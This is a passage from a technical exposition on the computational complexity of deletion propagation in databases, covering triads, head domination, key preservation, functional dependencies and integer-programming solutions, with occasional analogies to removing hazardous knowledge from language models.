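For a formula with $m$ clauses, the translation builds a ring of $12m$ facts for each variable. Any two neighboring facts in the ring form a witness together with a third fact that belongs to no other witness. Each ring contains $12m$ witnesses, and deleting a ring fact breaks two of them. Breaking them all with the fewest deletions means deleting every second fact in the ring, which takes $6m$ deletions. There are exactly two ways to do this, one representing the variable set to true and the other representing it set to false.

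The clauses connect the rings. For "$v_1$ or not $v_2$ or $v_3$", the translation takes one fact from each variable's ring and gives the three facts matching values, so that they form one more witness. The first and third are facts that "true" would delete, and the second is one that "false" would delete. If the chosen values satisfy the clause, the deletions already made in the rings break this witness too, and no further deletion is needed. Unused stretches of each ring separate the clauses, which prevents accidental witnesses. With $n$ variables, $6mn$ deletions are enough exactly when some choice of values satisfies every clause. A fast method for the triangle query would therefore also solve 3SAT quickly.

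Adding a condition can make the triangle easy again. Suppose the supplier must also be on an approved list $A$:

$$A(x),\ R(x, y),\ S(y, z),\ T(z, x).$$

Deleting $R(a, b)$ or $T(c, a)$ breaks only witnesses that involve supplier $a$. Deleting $A(a)$ breaks all of those witnesses and possibly others, and it is also a single deletion. A smallest deletion therefore never needs a fact from $R$ or $T$, and database theorists say that $A$ dominates both tables. Each witness now has only two facts worth deleting, one in $A$ and one in $S$, so a minimum cut in a network gives the smallest deletion. The network links the start to each supplier on the list and each fact in $S$ to the end. A link that cannot be cut joins supplier $a$ to the fact $S(b, c)$ whenever $R(a, b)$ and $T(c, a)$ are both in the database.

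### Which queries are easy in general?

The triangle is hard because it contains a structure that Freire and colleagues call a triad. A triad is a set of three atoms in which each pair is connected by a path that avoids every variable of the third. A path moves from atom to atom through shared variables. In the triangle, $R$ and $S$ share $y$, which does not appear in $T$, and the other two pairs are connected in the same way.

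Another query with a triad looks quite different:

$$A(x),\ B(y),\ C(z),\ W(x, y, z).$$

Here $A$, $B$ and $C$ share no variables, but $W$ connects them. The path from $A$ to $B$ runs through $W$ and uses only $x$ and $y$, so it avoids the one variable in $C$. Finding the smallest set of deletions for this query is also NP-hard.

The 2015 dichotomy covers every query that combines joins, projections and selections and uses no table twice. One first marks all dominated tables as closed to deletion, since some smallest deletion leaves them intact. If three of the remaining atoms form a triad, finding the smallest deletion is NP-hard. Otherwise it takes polynomial time, because one can convert the query into a linear one and use a minimum cut. Checking a query for triads is also fast. The triangle with an approved list has no triad because only $A$ and $S$ remain open to deletion.

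The dichotomy applies to removing one chosen result or all results. Removing only some of them can be harder. *Aggregated Deletion Propagation for Counting Conjunctive Query Answers* (Hu, Sun and colleagues, 2020) studies how to remove at least $k$ results, whichever they are, with the fewest deletions. One of its examples is a university that wants to shorten its waiting lists by a given amount. Take the query $A(x), R(x, y), B(y)$, which returns every pair $(x, y)$ that meets all three conditions. Removing all its results is easy because the query is linear, but by the paper's test, removing at least $k$ of them is NP-hard when $k$ can be any number. A developer who wanted to reduce hazardous conclusions to a tolerable number rather than to zero would face this version of the problem.

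### How do protected facts change the difficulty?

Protecting a table from deletions can make a hard query easy. In the triangle query, if the facts in $R$ must stay, each witness has only two facts that can be deleted, one in $S$ and one in $T$. A minimum cut then finds the smallest set of deletions. The query no longer has a triad, because a triad needs three atoms open to deletion.

Protecting a table can also make an easy query hard. The triangle with an approved list was easy because one could always delete $A(a)$ instead of a fact in $R$ or $T$. Protecting the approved list rules out this substitution. The atoms $R$, $S$ and $T$ then form a triad again, and the problem is as hard as the plain triangle.

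Giving entries on the approved list very large weights would have the same effect. A query that is easy when every fact counts equally can therefore be NP-hard when facts are weighted, for example by the model's confidence in each one.

Protected facts resemble a retain set, since both specify what a removal should leave alone. But protection strictly forbids deleting a stored fact, whereas a method such as RMU only penalizes changes on a sample of text. A retain set can also include derived conclusions, which can be lost even when the protected facts remain. In the worked example with Ann and Bob, Bob could still lose access to payroll even if all the memberships were protected.

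If the analogy with databases holds, the choice of what to protect also affects how hard it is to find the best removal. If a developer protected the general principles of a science and allowed only specific facts to be deleted, that could leave two deletable facts in each witness and make the problem easy. It could also make the problem hard by ruling out the one deletion that had kept it easy. The developer could tell which case applies only by knowing how the facts combine. In either case, protection cannot lower the minimum number of deletions, because it only removes options.

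### What changes when a query uses the same table twice?

Multi-step inference often uses the same kind of fact more than once. For example, we can conclude that Ada is Cal's grandmother from two facts about parents, that Ada is Bea's mother and that Bea is Cal's. If the table $R$ lists parents and their children, the query $R(x, y), R(y, z)$ is true when the database contains any grandparent. If the two steps used different tables, the query would be linear and the smallest set of deletions would be easy to find. *New Results for the Complexity of Resilience for Binary Conjunctive Queries* (Freire, Gatterbauer and colleagues, 2019) shows that finding this set is NP-hard when both steps use the same table.

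The network method fails because one fact can play two roles. If Cal also has a child, the fact that Bea is Cal's mother is the second step of one witness and the first step of another. It would need two links in the network, and a minimum cut would count them as two separate deletions.

The remaining facts also show why the problem is hard. If no grandparents are left, nobody is both a parent and a child in those facts, so everyone can be divided into two groups, with each fact linking a parent in the first group to a child in the second. Deleting as few facts as possible means finding the division that keeps the most facts. This is the directed maximum-cut problem, which is NP-hard even though finding a minimum cut is easy.

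When tables repeat, a query with a triad is still hard, but a query without one can be hard too. Freire and colleagues also prove that replacing different tables with the same one never makes the problem easier, as long as the new query has no redundant atoms. The condition matters because repetition can make some atoms redundant. For example, $R(x,y), R(z,y), R(z,w), R(x,w)$ is true whenever $R$ contains any row, so making it false requires deleting every row.

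Domination needs more care as well. Consider the query $A(x), R(x,y), R(y,z), R(z,x)$ and a database with these facts:

- $A(1)$ and $A(5)$
- $R(1,2)$, $R(2,3)$, $R(3,1)$, $R(2,5)$ and $R(5,1)$

All three witnesses use $R(1,2)$, so deleting that one fact is enough. If we could not delete facts from $R$, we would have to delete both facts in $A$. In the triangle with three different tables, each fact in $R$ involved only one value of $x$. Here $R(1,2)$ supports witnesses that start from 1 and from 5, so no single fact in $A$ can replace it.

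The 2019 paper classifies every query whose tables have at most two columns and which uses one table exactly twice and repeats no other. These queries are hard if they contain a triad or if the two uses of the repeated table share no variable. The rest fall into four patterns.

| Pattern | Core of the query | Smallest deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Chain | $R(x,y), R(y,z)$ | Always NP-hard |
| Confluence | $R(x,y), R(z,y)$ | Easy, unless protected tables connect $x$ and $z$ without going through $y$ |
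| Permutation | $R(x,y), R(y,x)$ | Easy alone or with $A(x)$, NP-hard with both $A(x)$ and $B(y)$ |
| Repeated variable | $R(x,x), R(x,y)$ | Always easy |

Of the four patterns, the chain most resembles step-by-step reasoning, and it is the only one with no easy cases. The paper settles only some of the cases where a query uses the table three times.

### Are longer chains harder?

Some inferences have no fixed number of steps. Suppose a database records who first heard a rumor, who tells things to whom, and who writes for the newspaper. The rumor reaches the newspaper if a chain of any length leads from a first hearer to a reporter. Amarilli and colleagues study such queries, called regular path queries, on networks with labeled links. They write this one as $ax^*b$, meaning one link labeled $a$, then any number labeled $x$, then one labeled $b$. Finding the fewest deletions that make this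 query false is the minimum-cut problem, which is easy even though a chain may use the "tells" table hundreds of times. The same problem is NP-hard for the grandparent query, written $aa$, which has only two steps.

The two queries differ in what may follow each fact. In the rumor query, a "tells" fact may lead to another "tells" fact or to a reporter, whatever came before it, so one link in the network is enough for each fact. In the grandparent query, a parent fact must lead to another parent fact if it is the first step, but it ends the chain if it is the second.

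Amarilli and colleagues prove that a minimum cut finds the smallest set of deletions for every "local" path query. A query is local if three lists describe it completely: the labels that may come first, the labels that may come last, and the pairs of labels that may follow each other. By contrast, the problem is NP-hard for the query $axb \mid cxd$, which looks for either of two three-step chains. The two chains can share a middle link, but one that begins with $a$ must end with $b$, and one that begins with $c$ must end with $d$.

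Limiting the length of a chain can make the problem harder. Another of their theorems covers queries that list a finite number of label sequences, none of which appears as an unbroken run inside another. If any sequence repeats a label, finding the smallest set of deletions is NP-hard. Suppose the rumor dies out after two retellings, so that only the sequences $ab$, $axb$ and $axxb$ count. The last sequence repeats $x$, so stopping the rumor with the fewest deletions is NP-hard, although it is easy when the rumor can travel any distance.

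This may matter for language models if people can use them to reliably combine a few facts but not a long series. The query with a length limit would then describe the hazard more accurately but be harder to solve. A developer could instead solve the version without a limit, whose minimum cut also breaks all the short chains but may delete more facts than necessary. This is an inference from the database results, and it assumes that the developer can list the relevant facts and permitted steps.

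A more general approach treats these deletion problems as valued constraint satisfaction, which means assigning values to variables so as to minimize a total penalty. For the rumor, one marks each person as "reached" or "not reached". If the facts that make people first hearers or reporters stay, first hearers must be marked "reached" and reporters "not reached". Each "tells" fact from a reached person to an unreached one adds 1 to the penalty, because it would have to be deleted. For grandparents, one marks each person as "parent" or "child", and every fact adds 1 unless it runs from someone marked "parent" to someone marked "child".

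Earlier work showed that every valued constraint satisfaction problem with a finite set of values is either solvable in polynomial time or NP-hard. Bodirsky, Semanišinová and Lutz (2023), in *The Complexity of Resilience Problems via Valued Constraint Satisfaction*, use this to prove that the same holds for finding the smallest set of deletions for any regular path query, including queries that follow links backward. They allow protected facts but assume that a fact can occur several times in the database, which has the same effect as giving it a weight. Amarilli and colleagues point out that the result gives no simple description of the easy queries, and that testing whether a query is easy can take exponential time.

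Many theorists expect a similar dichotomy for every query built from joins, projections and unions, including those that use a table more than once. Bodirsky and Semanišinová (2026), in *The Complexity of Resilience for Digraph Queries*, prove it for databases that consist of a single two-column table, again with repeated facts allowed. For example, their result covers any pattern of inference that uses only parent facts. The general conjecture was still open when they wrote, so a query that repeats a table and falls outside the classes solved so far needs its own proof.

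## When can one conclusion be removed without losing others?

Under the view criterion, the ideal deletion is side-effect-free, or harmless for short. Deciding whether a harmless deletion exists is NP-hard, even for the simple query about which users can open which files.

### Why is it hard to find a harmless deletion?

Buneman and colleagues prove this by translating monotone 3SAT into the query. Monotone 3SAT is a version of 3SAT in which no clause mixes plain and negated variables, and it is still NP-hard. Their example has five variables and three clauses, with a bar for "not":

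$$(\bar{x}_1 \vee \bar{x}_2 \vee \bar{x}_3) \wedge (x_2 \vee x_4 \vee x_5) \wedge (\bar{x}_1 \vee \bar{x}_3 \vee \bar{x}_4).$$

With names added, the formula becomes a database with five groups, two users and three files.

| User | Member of groups |
|---|---|
| Ann | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 |
| Ben | 2, 4, 5 |

| File | Open to groups |
|---|---|
| calendar | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 |
| songbook | 1, 2, 3 |
| rota | 1, 3, 4 |

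The target is (Ann, calendar), and Ann can open the calendar through all five groups. For each group, we must either remove Ann from the group or close the calendar to that group. Removing Ann from group 1 represents setting $x_1$ to true, and closing the calendar to group 1 represents setting $x_1$ to false. The five witnesses share no facts, so there are $2^5 = 32$ minimal deletions, one for each way of setting the variables.

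Each clause represents a result worth keeping. Ben can open the calendar only through groups 2, 4 and 5, so it must stay open to at least one of them. This means $x_2$, $x_4$ or $x_5$ must be true, which is the middle clause. Ann can open the songbook only through groups 1, 2 and 3, so she must stay in at least one of them. This means $x_1$, $x_2$ or $x_3$ must be false, which is the first clause. Her access to the rota gives the last clause in the same way. Ben's access to the songbook and the rota is never at risk, because it doesn't depend on Ann's memberships or on who can open the calendar.

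A harmless deletion therefore exists exactly when some choice of values satisfies every clause. In this example, 22 of the 32 minimal deletions are harmless. One of those 22 removes Ann from group 2 and closes the calendar to the other four groups. A formula with $n$ variables and $m$ clauses needs only $2n + 3m$ facts, so a fast method for finding harmless deletions would also solve monotone 3SAT quickly.

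The proof needs a target with many witnesses. With only ten, a computer can simply try all the minimal deletions.

Approximating the minimum number of lost results is no easier, whatever the approximation factor. When the minimum is zero, any multiple of it is also zero, so the algorithm would still have to find a harmless deletion whenever one exists, which is NP-hard.

### Which queries avoid this problem?

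A query result can be removed without losing others if the query uses only selection, projection and union, and each stored fact produces only one result. Suppose a query lists everyone who belongs to at least one group. To remove Ann from the list, we have to delete all her memberships, and this affects nobody else. If a query instead lists everyone who is a parent or a child, the fact that Ada is Bea's mother produces two results, so deleting it to remove Ada may remove Bea as well. That loss is unavoidable, but the best deletion is still easy to find because it is the only minimal one.

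When a query uses only selection and join, each result has a single witness, so deleting any one fact in that witness removes the result. Suppose the query about users and files also shows the group. To remove (Ann, choir, calendar), we can delete either Ann's membership of the choir or the choir's access to the calendar. We count the other results that depend on each fact and delete the fact with the lower count. If a query joins $k$ tables, there are only $k$ facts to compare.

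### Does it help to keep the keys?

A key is a column, or a set of columns, whose values identify a row of a table. *On the Complexity of Annotation Propagation and View Update Analyses* (Cong, Fan and colleagues, 2012) studies key-preserving views, which keep the key columns of every table they use. Each result therefore identifies the rows that produced it, even if the view drops other columns.

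In their example, one table lists which authors publish in which journals, and another lists which topics each journal covers.

| Author | Journal |
|---|---|
| Joe | TKDE |
| John | TKDE |
| Tom | TKDE |
| John | TODS |

| Journal | Topic |
|---|---|
| TKDE | XML |
| TKDE | CUBE |
| TODS | XML |

A database view pairs authors with topics through journals, and someone wants to remove (John, XML) because John does not work on XML. This pair has two witnesses, or sets of source rows that produce it, one through each of two journals. Both must be broken, and breaking the one through TKDE always removes other pairs from the view. Deleting (John, TKDE) also removes (John, CUBE), while deleting (TKDE, XML) also removes (Joe, XML) and (Tom, XML).

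If the view also includes the journal, it preserves the keys. A single deletion then removes (John, TKDE, XML), and either one or two other results are lost, depending on which deletion is chosen. Cong and colleagues prove that for every key-preserving view built from selections, projections and joins, it takes polynomial time to find a harmless deletion for a single target, if one exists.

But keeping the keys also changes the task. The larger view lists John's supposed work on XML twice, once for each journal, so removing it completely means removing two targets. Similarly, a developer would have to block every route to a hazardous conclusion, because a person needs only one to reach it. The view without the keys describes that requirement better, although it is also the harder case.

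Finding a harmless deletion remains NP-hard for queries that combine joins and unions, even when they keep the keys, because the union can still produce the same result in several ways.

### What is head domination?

Key preservation is sufficient to make a single removal easy, but not necessary. The exact boundary depends on which columns the result shows. We can write the query about users and files as

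$$Q(u, f) \leftarrow UserGroup(u, g),\ GroupFile(g, f).$$

The variables on the left, here the user $u$ and the file $f$, are output variables. The group $g$ is a hidden variable ("existential" in database papers) because the query uses it to join the tables and then drops it.

Hu and Sintos (2023), in *Finding Smallest Witnesses for Conjunctive Queries*, give a definition of head domination that amounts to this test:

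1. Connect any two atoms that share a hidden variable. This divides the atoms into clusters, some of which may contain only one atom.
2. For each cluster, list all the output variables that appear in it.
3. Check whether a single atom, inside or outside the cluster, contains every variable on the list.

The query has head domination if every cluster passes. The query above fails because its two atoms form one cluster, whose output variables are $u$ and $f$, and neither atom contains both.

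Suppose a user must also sign an agreement for each file:

$$Q(u, f) \leftarrow UserGroup(u, g),\ GroupFile(g, f),\ Signed(u, f).$$

Now one atom contains both output variables, and the query passes. We can remove (Ann, calendar) by deleting Ann's agreement for the calendar, because every witness for that result includes the agreement and no other result depends on it. Makhija and Gatterbauer apply similar reasoning to a query in which every table contains all the output columns, so the facts behind one result cannot support another.

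The number of columns a query shows is a poor guide to its difficulty. For the original two tables, the query is easy if it shows one column or all three, but hard if it shows only the user and the file.

| Columns shown | Head domination? | Removing one result |
|---|---|---|
| User | Yes | Delete the user's memberships in groups that can open files; no other result is lost |
| User and file | No | NP-hard |
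| User, group and file | Yes | Delete the membership or the group's access, whichever loses less |

In the easy cases, a simple method finds the best deletion. For each table, it considers deleting all the facts in that table that belong to a witness for the target. Each of these deletions removes the target, because every witness includes a fact from every table. The method then picks the deletion that loses the fewest other results. Kimelfeld, Vondrák and Williams (2012), in *Maximizing conjunctive views in deletion propagation*, call this the unidimensional algorithm.

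Head domination guarantees that no deletion spread over several tables can do better than the best deletion from a single table. Clusters share no hidden variables, so if each could still be satisfied with the target's values, their facts would combine into a witness for the target. Any deletion that removes the target must therefore make at least one cluster impossible to satisfy with those values. This also removes every other result with the same values in that cluster's output columns. Head domination ensures that some table contains all of those columns. Deleting only that table's facts for the target can remove only results that share these values, all of which the original deletion also removes.

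Without head domination, the unidimensional algorithm can miss a harmless deletion. This happens in the choir and garden club example because the only harmless deletion takes one fact from each table.

Kimelfeld and colleagues prove that, for any query that combines joins, projections and selections and uses no table twice, either the unidimensional algorithm always finds the best deletion or the problem is hard even to approximate closely. They measure approximation by counting the results that survive, which avoids the difficulty with zero losses. If the best deletion keeps 100 results and an algorithm keeps 90, the approximation ratio is 0.9. Each hard query has some ratio below 1 that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee unless P = NP. Hu and Sintos note that this ratio may differ from query to query.

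If the comparison with language models holds, a developer should look for a kind of fact that is specific to the hazardous conclusion and needed by every route to it, as every route to the calendar needed a signed agreement. Removing such facts would block the conclusion and do little other damage. A conclusion built entirely from general facts, each of which also supports harmless conclusions, is more like the query that fails the test. To tell which case applies, the developer would need to know every route to the conclusion, including those that rely on facts outside the model.

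### How do rules about the data help?

Head domination depends only on the query, so it doesn't account for regularities in the data. Many databases follow rules such as "each user belongs to only one group." These rules are called functional dependencies, in which the values in some columns determine the value in another. Any one of four such rules makes the original query about users and files easy.

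| Rule | How to remove (Ann, calendar) | Other results lost |
|---|---|---|
| Each user belongs to one group | Delete Ann's membership or the group's access to the calendar | Possibly some; choose the smaller loss |
| Each file is open to one group | Same two options | Possibly some; choose the smaller loss |
| Each group has one member | Close the calendar to all of Ann's groups | None |
| Each group can open one file | Remove Ann from every group that can open the calendar | None |

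Under the first two rules, the target has only one witness. Under the third, Ann's groups have no other members who could lose access to the calendar. Under the fourth, the groups she leaves give her access to nothing else.

The surprise party follows the fourth pattern. Each date falls on only one weekday, so deleting every booking that reveals the party's date removes the party's weekday without removing any other event's.

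Kimelfeld (2012), in *A dichotomy in the complexity of deletion propagation with functional dependencies*, extends head domination to account for such rules. His condition covers both the queries with plain head domination and the key-preserving ones, again provided no table appears twice. If a query meets the condition, an algorithm much like the unidimensional one finds the best deletion. If not, even deciding whether a harmless deletion exists is NP-complete (both NP-hard and in NP). The hardness that Buneman and colleagues proved for one query therefore applies to every query that fails the condition.

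Buneman and colleagues are fairly optimistic about ordinary databases, because most joins in practice follow keys. It is less clear that reasoning from general knowledge follows keys, because while a person has only one date of birth, a substance has many uses and a symptom has many possible causes.

### What if many conclusions have to go?

A developer would usually have more than one target. Kimelfeld, Vondrák and Woodruff (2013), in *Multi-Tuple Deletion Propagation*, study how to remove any chosen set of results from one view with the fewest other losses. They divide the queries that use no table twice into three classes:

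- queries for which finding the best deletion takes polynomial time
- queries for which this is NP-hard, but a polynomial-time algorithm can keep the loss within a constant factor of the minimum
- queries for which guaranteeing any factor at all is NP-hard

The examples about users and files include one query from each class. If every user signs a separate agreement for each file, each agreement supports only one result. We can therefore delete the agreements for any number of targets without losing other results.

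If the view shows the user, group and file, removing one result is easy, but removing many is NP-hard. Within a single group, every member can open every file the group can open, so the results form a full grid with a row for each member and a column for each file. Removing a member deletes a row, and closing a file to the group deletes a column. We have to delete rows and columns until no result targeted for removal remains, while keeping as many cells as possible. This is the same as finding the largest grid, in number of cells, that contains no target, which is a known NP-hard problem called maximum edge biclique.

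This query falls into the middle class because each result has a single witness with two facts. We can solve an easier version of the problem that allows fractional deletions, such as 0.6 of a fact, and then fully delete every fact whose fraction is at least one half. The two fractions for each target must add up to at least 1, so at least one of them is always one half or more. This rounding at most doubles the loss.

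We can also check quickly whether a harmless deletion exists for this view. A fact is safe to delete if every result it supports is a target, and a harmless deletion exists exactly when each target depends on at least one safe fact. But Cong and colleagues prove that finding the smallest harmless deletion is NP-hard for views built from joins alone. In their proof, every result in the view is a target, so no deletion can do any damage and the only difficulty is deleting as few facts as possible.

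If the view shows only the user and the file, no approximation factor is possible. This was already true for one target.

People also ask a model many kinds of questions, which corresponds to having several views of the same source. Cai and colleagues show that this can make the problem much harder, even if every view keeps all its columns. They translate red-blue set cover, the problem of choosing sets that together contain every blue element and as few red elements as possible, into a deletion problem. Each set becomes a stored fact, and each element becomes a result that depends on all the facts for the sets containing it. The blue elements are the targets, and the red elements are the results worth keeping. Deleting a fact removes every result that depends on it, so the sets that cover all the blue elements and the fewest red ones correspond to the least damaging deletion.

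This is close to the situation of a developer who has listed the facts behind each hazardous and each harmless conclusion. Cai and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a loss within any constant factor of the minimum. They state the result for as few as two views, but the proof they sketch uses one view per element. An element that belongs to many sets needs a long join, so the queries grow with the instance. If the queries are fixed and keep all their columns, each witness has at most a fixed number of facts, $k$. Rounding every fraction of at least $1/k$ up to 1 then keeps the loss within $k$ times the minimum. The stronger hardness result therefore matters most for conclusions that depend on many facts at once.

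### Is one criterion harder than the other?

Buneman and colleagues found that the same combinations of operations are easy under both criteria. But an individual query can be easy under either criterion and hard under the other.

The query about users and files is easy under the source criterion and NP-hard under the view criterion. The same is true of the three-table query from Freire and colleagues, in which the smallest deletion and the least damaging one differ. That query contains no triad, so a minimum cut finds the smallest deletion, but it lacks head domination, so finding the least damaging deletion is NP-hard.

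For the triangle query, the reverse is true. Finding the smallest deletion that makes it false is NP-hard, but avoiding damage to the rest of the view is easy, because a yes-or-no query has only one result. Deleting every fact in one of the three tables is therefore optimal under the view criterion, however large the table is.

That example may seem like a technicality, since the view is so small. But the same can happen with a view that contains many results. Suppose the table of suppliers and parts also records the brand under which a supplier sells a part:

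$$Q(w) \leftarrow R(x, y, w),\ S(y, z),\ T(z, x).$$

The query lists every brand $w$ for which some supplier $x$ sells a part $y$ that goes into a project $z$ that buys from $x$. Once we fix the brand, the joins among $x$, $y$ and $z$ still form a triangle, so finding the smallest deletion that removes the brand is NP-hard. But under the view criterion, we can delete all the rows of $R$ for that brand, and every other brand stays in the view.

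Both criteria can also be hard at once. If $S$ records each project's city and the query returns brand-city pairs, fixing the pair still leaves a triangle, but no table contains both the brand and the city.

| What the query returns | Fewest facts deleted | Fewest other results lost |
|---|---|---|
| User, group and file | Easy | Easy |
| User and file | Easy | NP-hard |
| Whether any triangle exists | NP-hard | Trivial |
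| Brands with a triangle | NP-hard | Easy, with no loss |
| Brand and city pairs with a triangle | NP-hard | NP-hard |

An easy solution under the view criterion may also delete far more facts than necessary. Suppose a supplier sells 1,000 parts under one brand, all for a single project. Deleting all 1,000 rows for that brand removes it from the view without affecting other results. Deleting the single fact that the project buys from this supplier would also remove the brand, but it could remove the supplier's other brands from the view too.

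## What can be done when the exact problem is hard?

Even when the problem is NP-hard, an exact method may be fast in practice, because the worst-case databases in hardness proofs, such as rings of facts that encode logical formulas, may look nothing like real data. A fast approximate method may also come close to the optimum, since the proofs mostly concern finding exact optima.

### How hard are typical databases?

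Makhija and Gatterbauer (2022), in *A Unified Approach for Resilience and Causal Responsibility with Integer Linear Programming*, timed exact solutions with Gurobi, a commercial optimization program. For one query, which links customers, orders, order lines, part suppliers and suppliers in a cycle, they computed the smallest number of other facts one must delete before the query's answer depends on one chosen fact. This problem is NP-hard for that query in general, but on standard business test data the solving time grew only polynomially. Every join in the data followed a key, and Gurobi benefited from this even though its input did not identify the keys.

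Other hard queries took much longer. Solving time on random data rose steeply with database size for the query $A(x), B(y), C(z), W(x,y,z)$, which has a triad, and for the two-step chain $R(x,y), R(y,z)$. But for more complicated queries, the researchers had trouble generating random data on which solving time grew exponentially, so it makes sense to try an exact method before settling for an approximate one.

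### What is generalized deletion propagation?

Makhija and Gatterbauer later put the main versions of deletion propagation into a single form, so one program can solve them all. The user supplies four sets of views of the same source.

| Set of views | Requirement | Type |
|---|---|---|
| $Q_{del}$ | Each view loses at least a given number of results | Hard constraint |
| $Q_{pres}$ | Each view keeps at least a given number of results | Hard constraint |
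| $Q_{min}$ | The views lose as few results as possible | Objective |
| $Q_{max}$ | The views lose as many results as possible | Objective |

Let $\Delta Q(T)$ be the total number of results that a set of views $Q$ loses when we delete the facts in $T$. The task is to find

$$\min_T \; \Delta Q_{min}(T) - \Delta Q_{max}(T)$$

among the deletions that meet both hard constraints. All the queries must be monotone, but they may contain unions and use a table more than once.

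The earlier problems are special cases of this framework. If $Q_{del}$ contains only the target, putting the stored tables in $Q_{min}$ gives the source criterion, and putting the original query there gives the view criterion. To remove any $k$ results, as Hu and colleagues do, we set the required number in $Q_{del}$ to $k$. The framework also covers the smallest witness problem, which is to delete as many facts as possible without losing any result. For this, we put the view in $Q_{pres}$ and the stored tables in $Q_{max}$.

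The view criterion counts losses only in the view that contains the target, and it doesn't protect any particular result. Generalized deletion propagation can protect chosen results and count losses in a different view. For example, an airline can cut costs in one view and count the lost connections in another.

This makes it the best fit for hazardous knowledge among the versions discussed so far. $Q_{del}$ would contain the hazardous conclusions, which must all be removed. $Q_{pres}$ would contain the conclusions that must be kept, and $Q_{min}$ would contain a sample of other harmless ones. $Q_{max}$ could stay empty, because losing ordinary knowledge is never a goal. Applying this version to models is again an inference from databases, and also assumes that a developer can write these views down.

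Stating the requirements separately also shows when they conflict. In the original example, suppose Ann must lose access to payroll, Bob must keep it, and Ann must keep access to the notes. No deletion satisfies all three, because breaking the witness through g1 removes either Ann's access to the notes or Bob's access to payroll. The developer could learn this from a solver before deleting anything, and then decide which requirement to relax.

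### How do we write this as an integer program?

An integer program minimizes a weighted sum of whole-number variables, subject to linear equations and inequalities. Suppose Ann must lose access to payroll, Bob must keep his because he pays the salaries, and as few other results as possible should disappear.

Each stored fact gets a variable that equals 1 if we delete the fact and 0 if we keep it.

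| Variables | Facts |
|---|---|
| $a_1, a_2$ | Ann's memberships of g1 and g2 |
| $b_1$ | Bob's membership of g1 |
| $p_1, p_2$ | Access to payroll for g1 and g2 |
| $n_1$ | g1's access to the notes |
| $l_2$ | g2's access to the plan |

Three more variables equal 1 if a result disappears: $y_1$ for Ann's access to the notes, $y_2$ for her access to the plan, and $y_3$ for Bob's access to the notes. The objective is to minimize $y_1 + y_2 + y_3$, subject to these constraints:

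$$\begin{aligned}
a_1 + p_1 \ge 1, \quad a_2 + p_2 \ge 1 & \quad \text{(Ann loses payroll)} \\
b_1 = 0, \quad p_1 = 0 & \quad \text{(Bob keeps payroll)} \\
y_1 \ge a_1, \quad y_1 \ge n_1 & \quad \text{(Ann's notes)} \\
y_2 \ge a_2, \quad y_2 \ge l_2 & \quad \text{(Ann's plan)} \\
y_3 \ge b_1, \quad y_3 \ge n_1 & \quad \text{(Bob's notes)}
\end{aligned}$$

Since $p_1 = 0$, the first constraint makes $a_1 = 1$, which makes $y_1 = 1$, so Ann loses the notes. We can break the other witness by setting $p_2 = 1$ and leaving $a_2$ at 0, which loses no further results. The best solution therefore deletes (Ann, g1) and (g2, payroll) and loses one other result.

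When a result has several witnesses, each witness needs its own variable. Suppose Ann can also read the notes through g3. Let $z_1$ and $z_3$ equal 1 if the witnesses through g1 and g3 are broken. Each must be at least as large as the variable of every fact in its witness. The constraint on $y_1$ becomes

$$y_1 \ge z_1 + z_3 - 1,$$

which makes $y_1$ equal 1 only if both witnesses are broken. The minimum loss is then zero, as in the earlier example with g3.

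Writing such a program requires a list of every witness for every result in the four sets of views. A database can compute this list in polynomial time when the queries are fixed. In Makhija and Gatterbauer's tests, the number of witnesses predicted the solving time very well, regardless of the number of facts or joined tables.

### What is linear relaxation?

Integer programming is itself NP-hard, so this translation doesn't make the problem easier. The difficulty comes from requiring the variables to be whole numbers. Linear relaxation drops that requirement and lets them take any value between 0 and 1. The result is a linear program, which a computer can solve in polynomial time.

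The relaxed solution may include deleting 0.6 of a fact, which is impossible, but it is still useful. Relaxation allows every whole-number solution and adds others, so the relaxed minimum is never higher than the true one. If the relaxed solution consists of whole numbers, it is an optimal deletion, and the computer has solved the exact problem in the time it takes to solve a linear program.

Gurobi solves the relaxation first and then looks for whole-number solutions. It can stop as soon as it finds one that matches the relaxed minimum. Otherwise it keeps splitting the problem into cases, such as deleting a certain fact or keeping it, and this can take exponential time.

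For the source criterion, Makhija and Gatterbauer proved that the relaxed minimum equals the true minimum for every query that has no triad and uses no table twice, so a user doesn't need to recognize that such a query is easy or build a network for it.

Relaxation can fail when a query uses a table twice. Suppose Ann tells Ben things, Ben tells Cat, and Cat tells Ann, and we want to ensure that nobody who hears something can pass it on. If we call these three facts $a$, $b$ and $c$, the witnesses are $\{a,b\}$, $\{b,c\}$ and $\{a,c\}$. The program minimizes $x_a + x_b + x_c$ subject to

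$$x_a + x_b \ge 1, \quad x_b + x_c \ge 1, \quad x_a + x_c \ge 1.$$

Setting every variable to 0.5 satisfies all three constraints, for a total of 1.5. No relaxed solution has a lower total, because adding the constraints gives $2(x_a + x_b + x_c) \ge 3$. The true minimum is 2, since deleting only one fact leaves a witness intact. Here a solver can round 1.5 up to 2, because the number of deletions must be whole. But with 1,000 such separate triangles, the relaxed minimum is 1,500 and the true minimum is 2,000, so rounding up no longer gives the true minimum.

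A fractional solution doesn't prove that the problem is hard. Makhija and Gatterbauer state that the relaxation is also exact under the view criterion for every query with head domination, but their proof assumes that these queries always allow a harmless deletion, which is not true of those that show every column. Suppose a group has two members, two files and two rooms, and a query lists all eight combinations of member, file and room. To remove one combination, we must delete one of the three facts behind it, which also removes three other combinations. The relaxation can instead delete a third of each fact. Six other combinations then count as one third lost each, for a total loss of 2 rather than 3. The problem is still easy, because we only have to compare three possible deletions.

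### How fast is the general method?

Two integer programs can have the same whole-number solutions but different relaxations. Suppose Ann belongs to the choir, which can open the calendar and the songbook. We want to delete as many facts as possible while keeping Ann on the list of people who can open at least one file. We can delete only one, the choir's access to either the calendar or the songbook. With the more obvious constraints, the relaxation deletes half of each of the three facts, for a total of 1.5, because it counts two half-broken witnesses as one intact witness.

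Makhija and Gatterbauer close this gap with what they call a smoothing constraint. One surviving witness is enough to keep a result, so the program needs to mark only one as surviving. Ann's membership belongs to both witnesses, so it must stay whichever one the program marks. If $m$ is the variable for her membership and $z_1$ and $z_2$ are the variables for the witnesses, the new constraint is

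$$m \le z_1 + z_2 - 1.$$

Keeping Ann on the list already requires $z_1 + z_2 \le 1$, so $m$ must be 0. The relaxed solution can then delete at most one fact in total, which matches the true answer.

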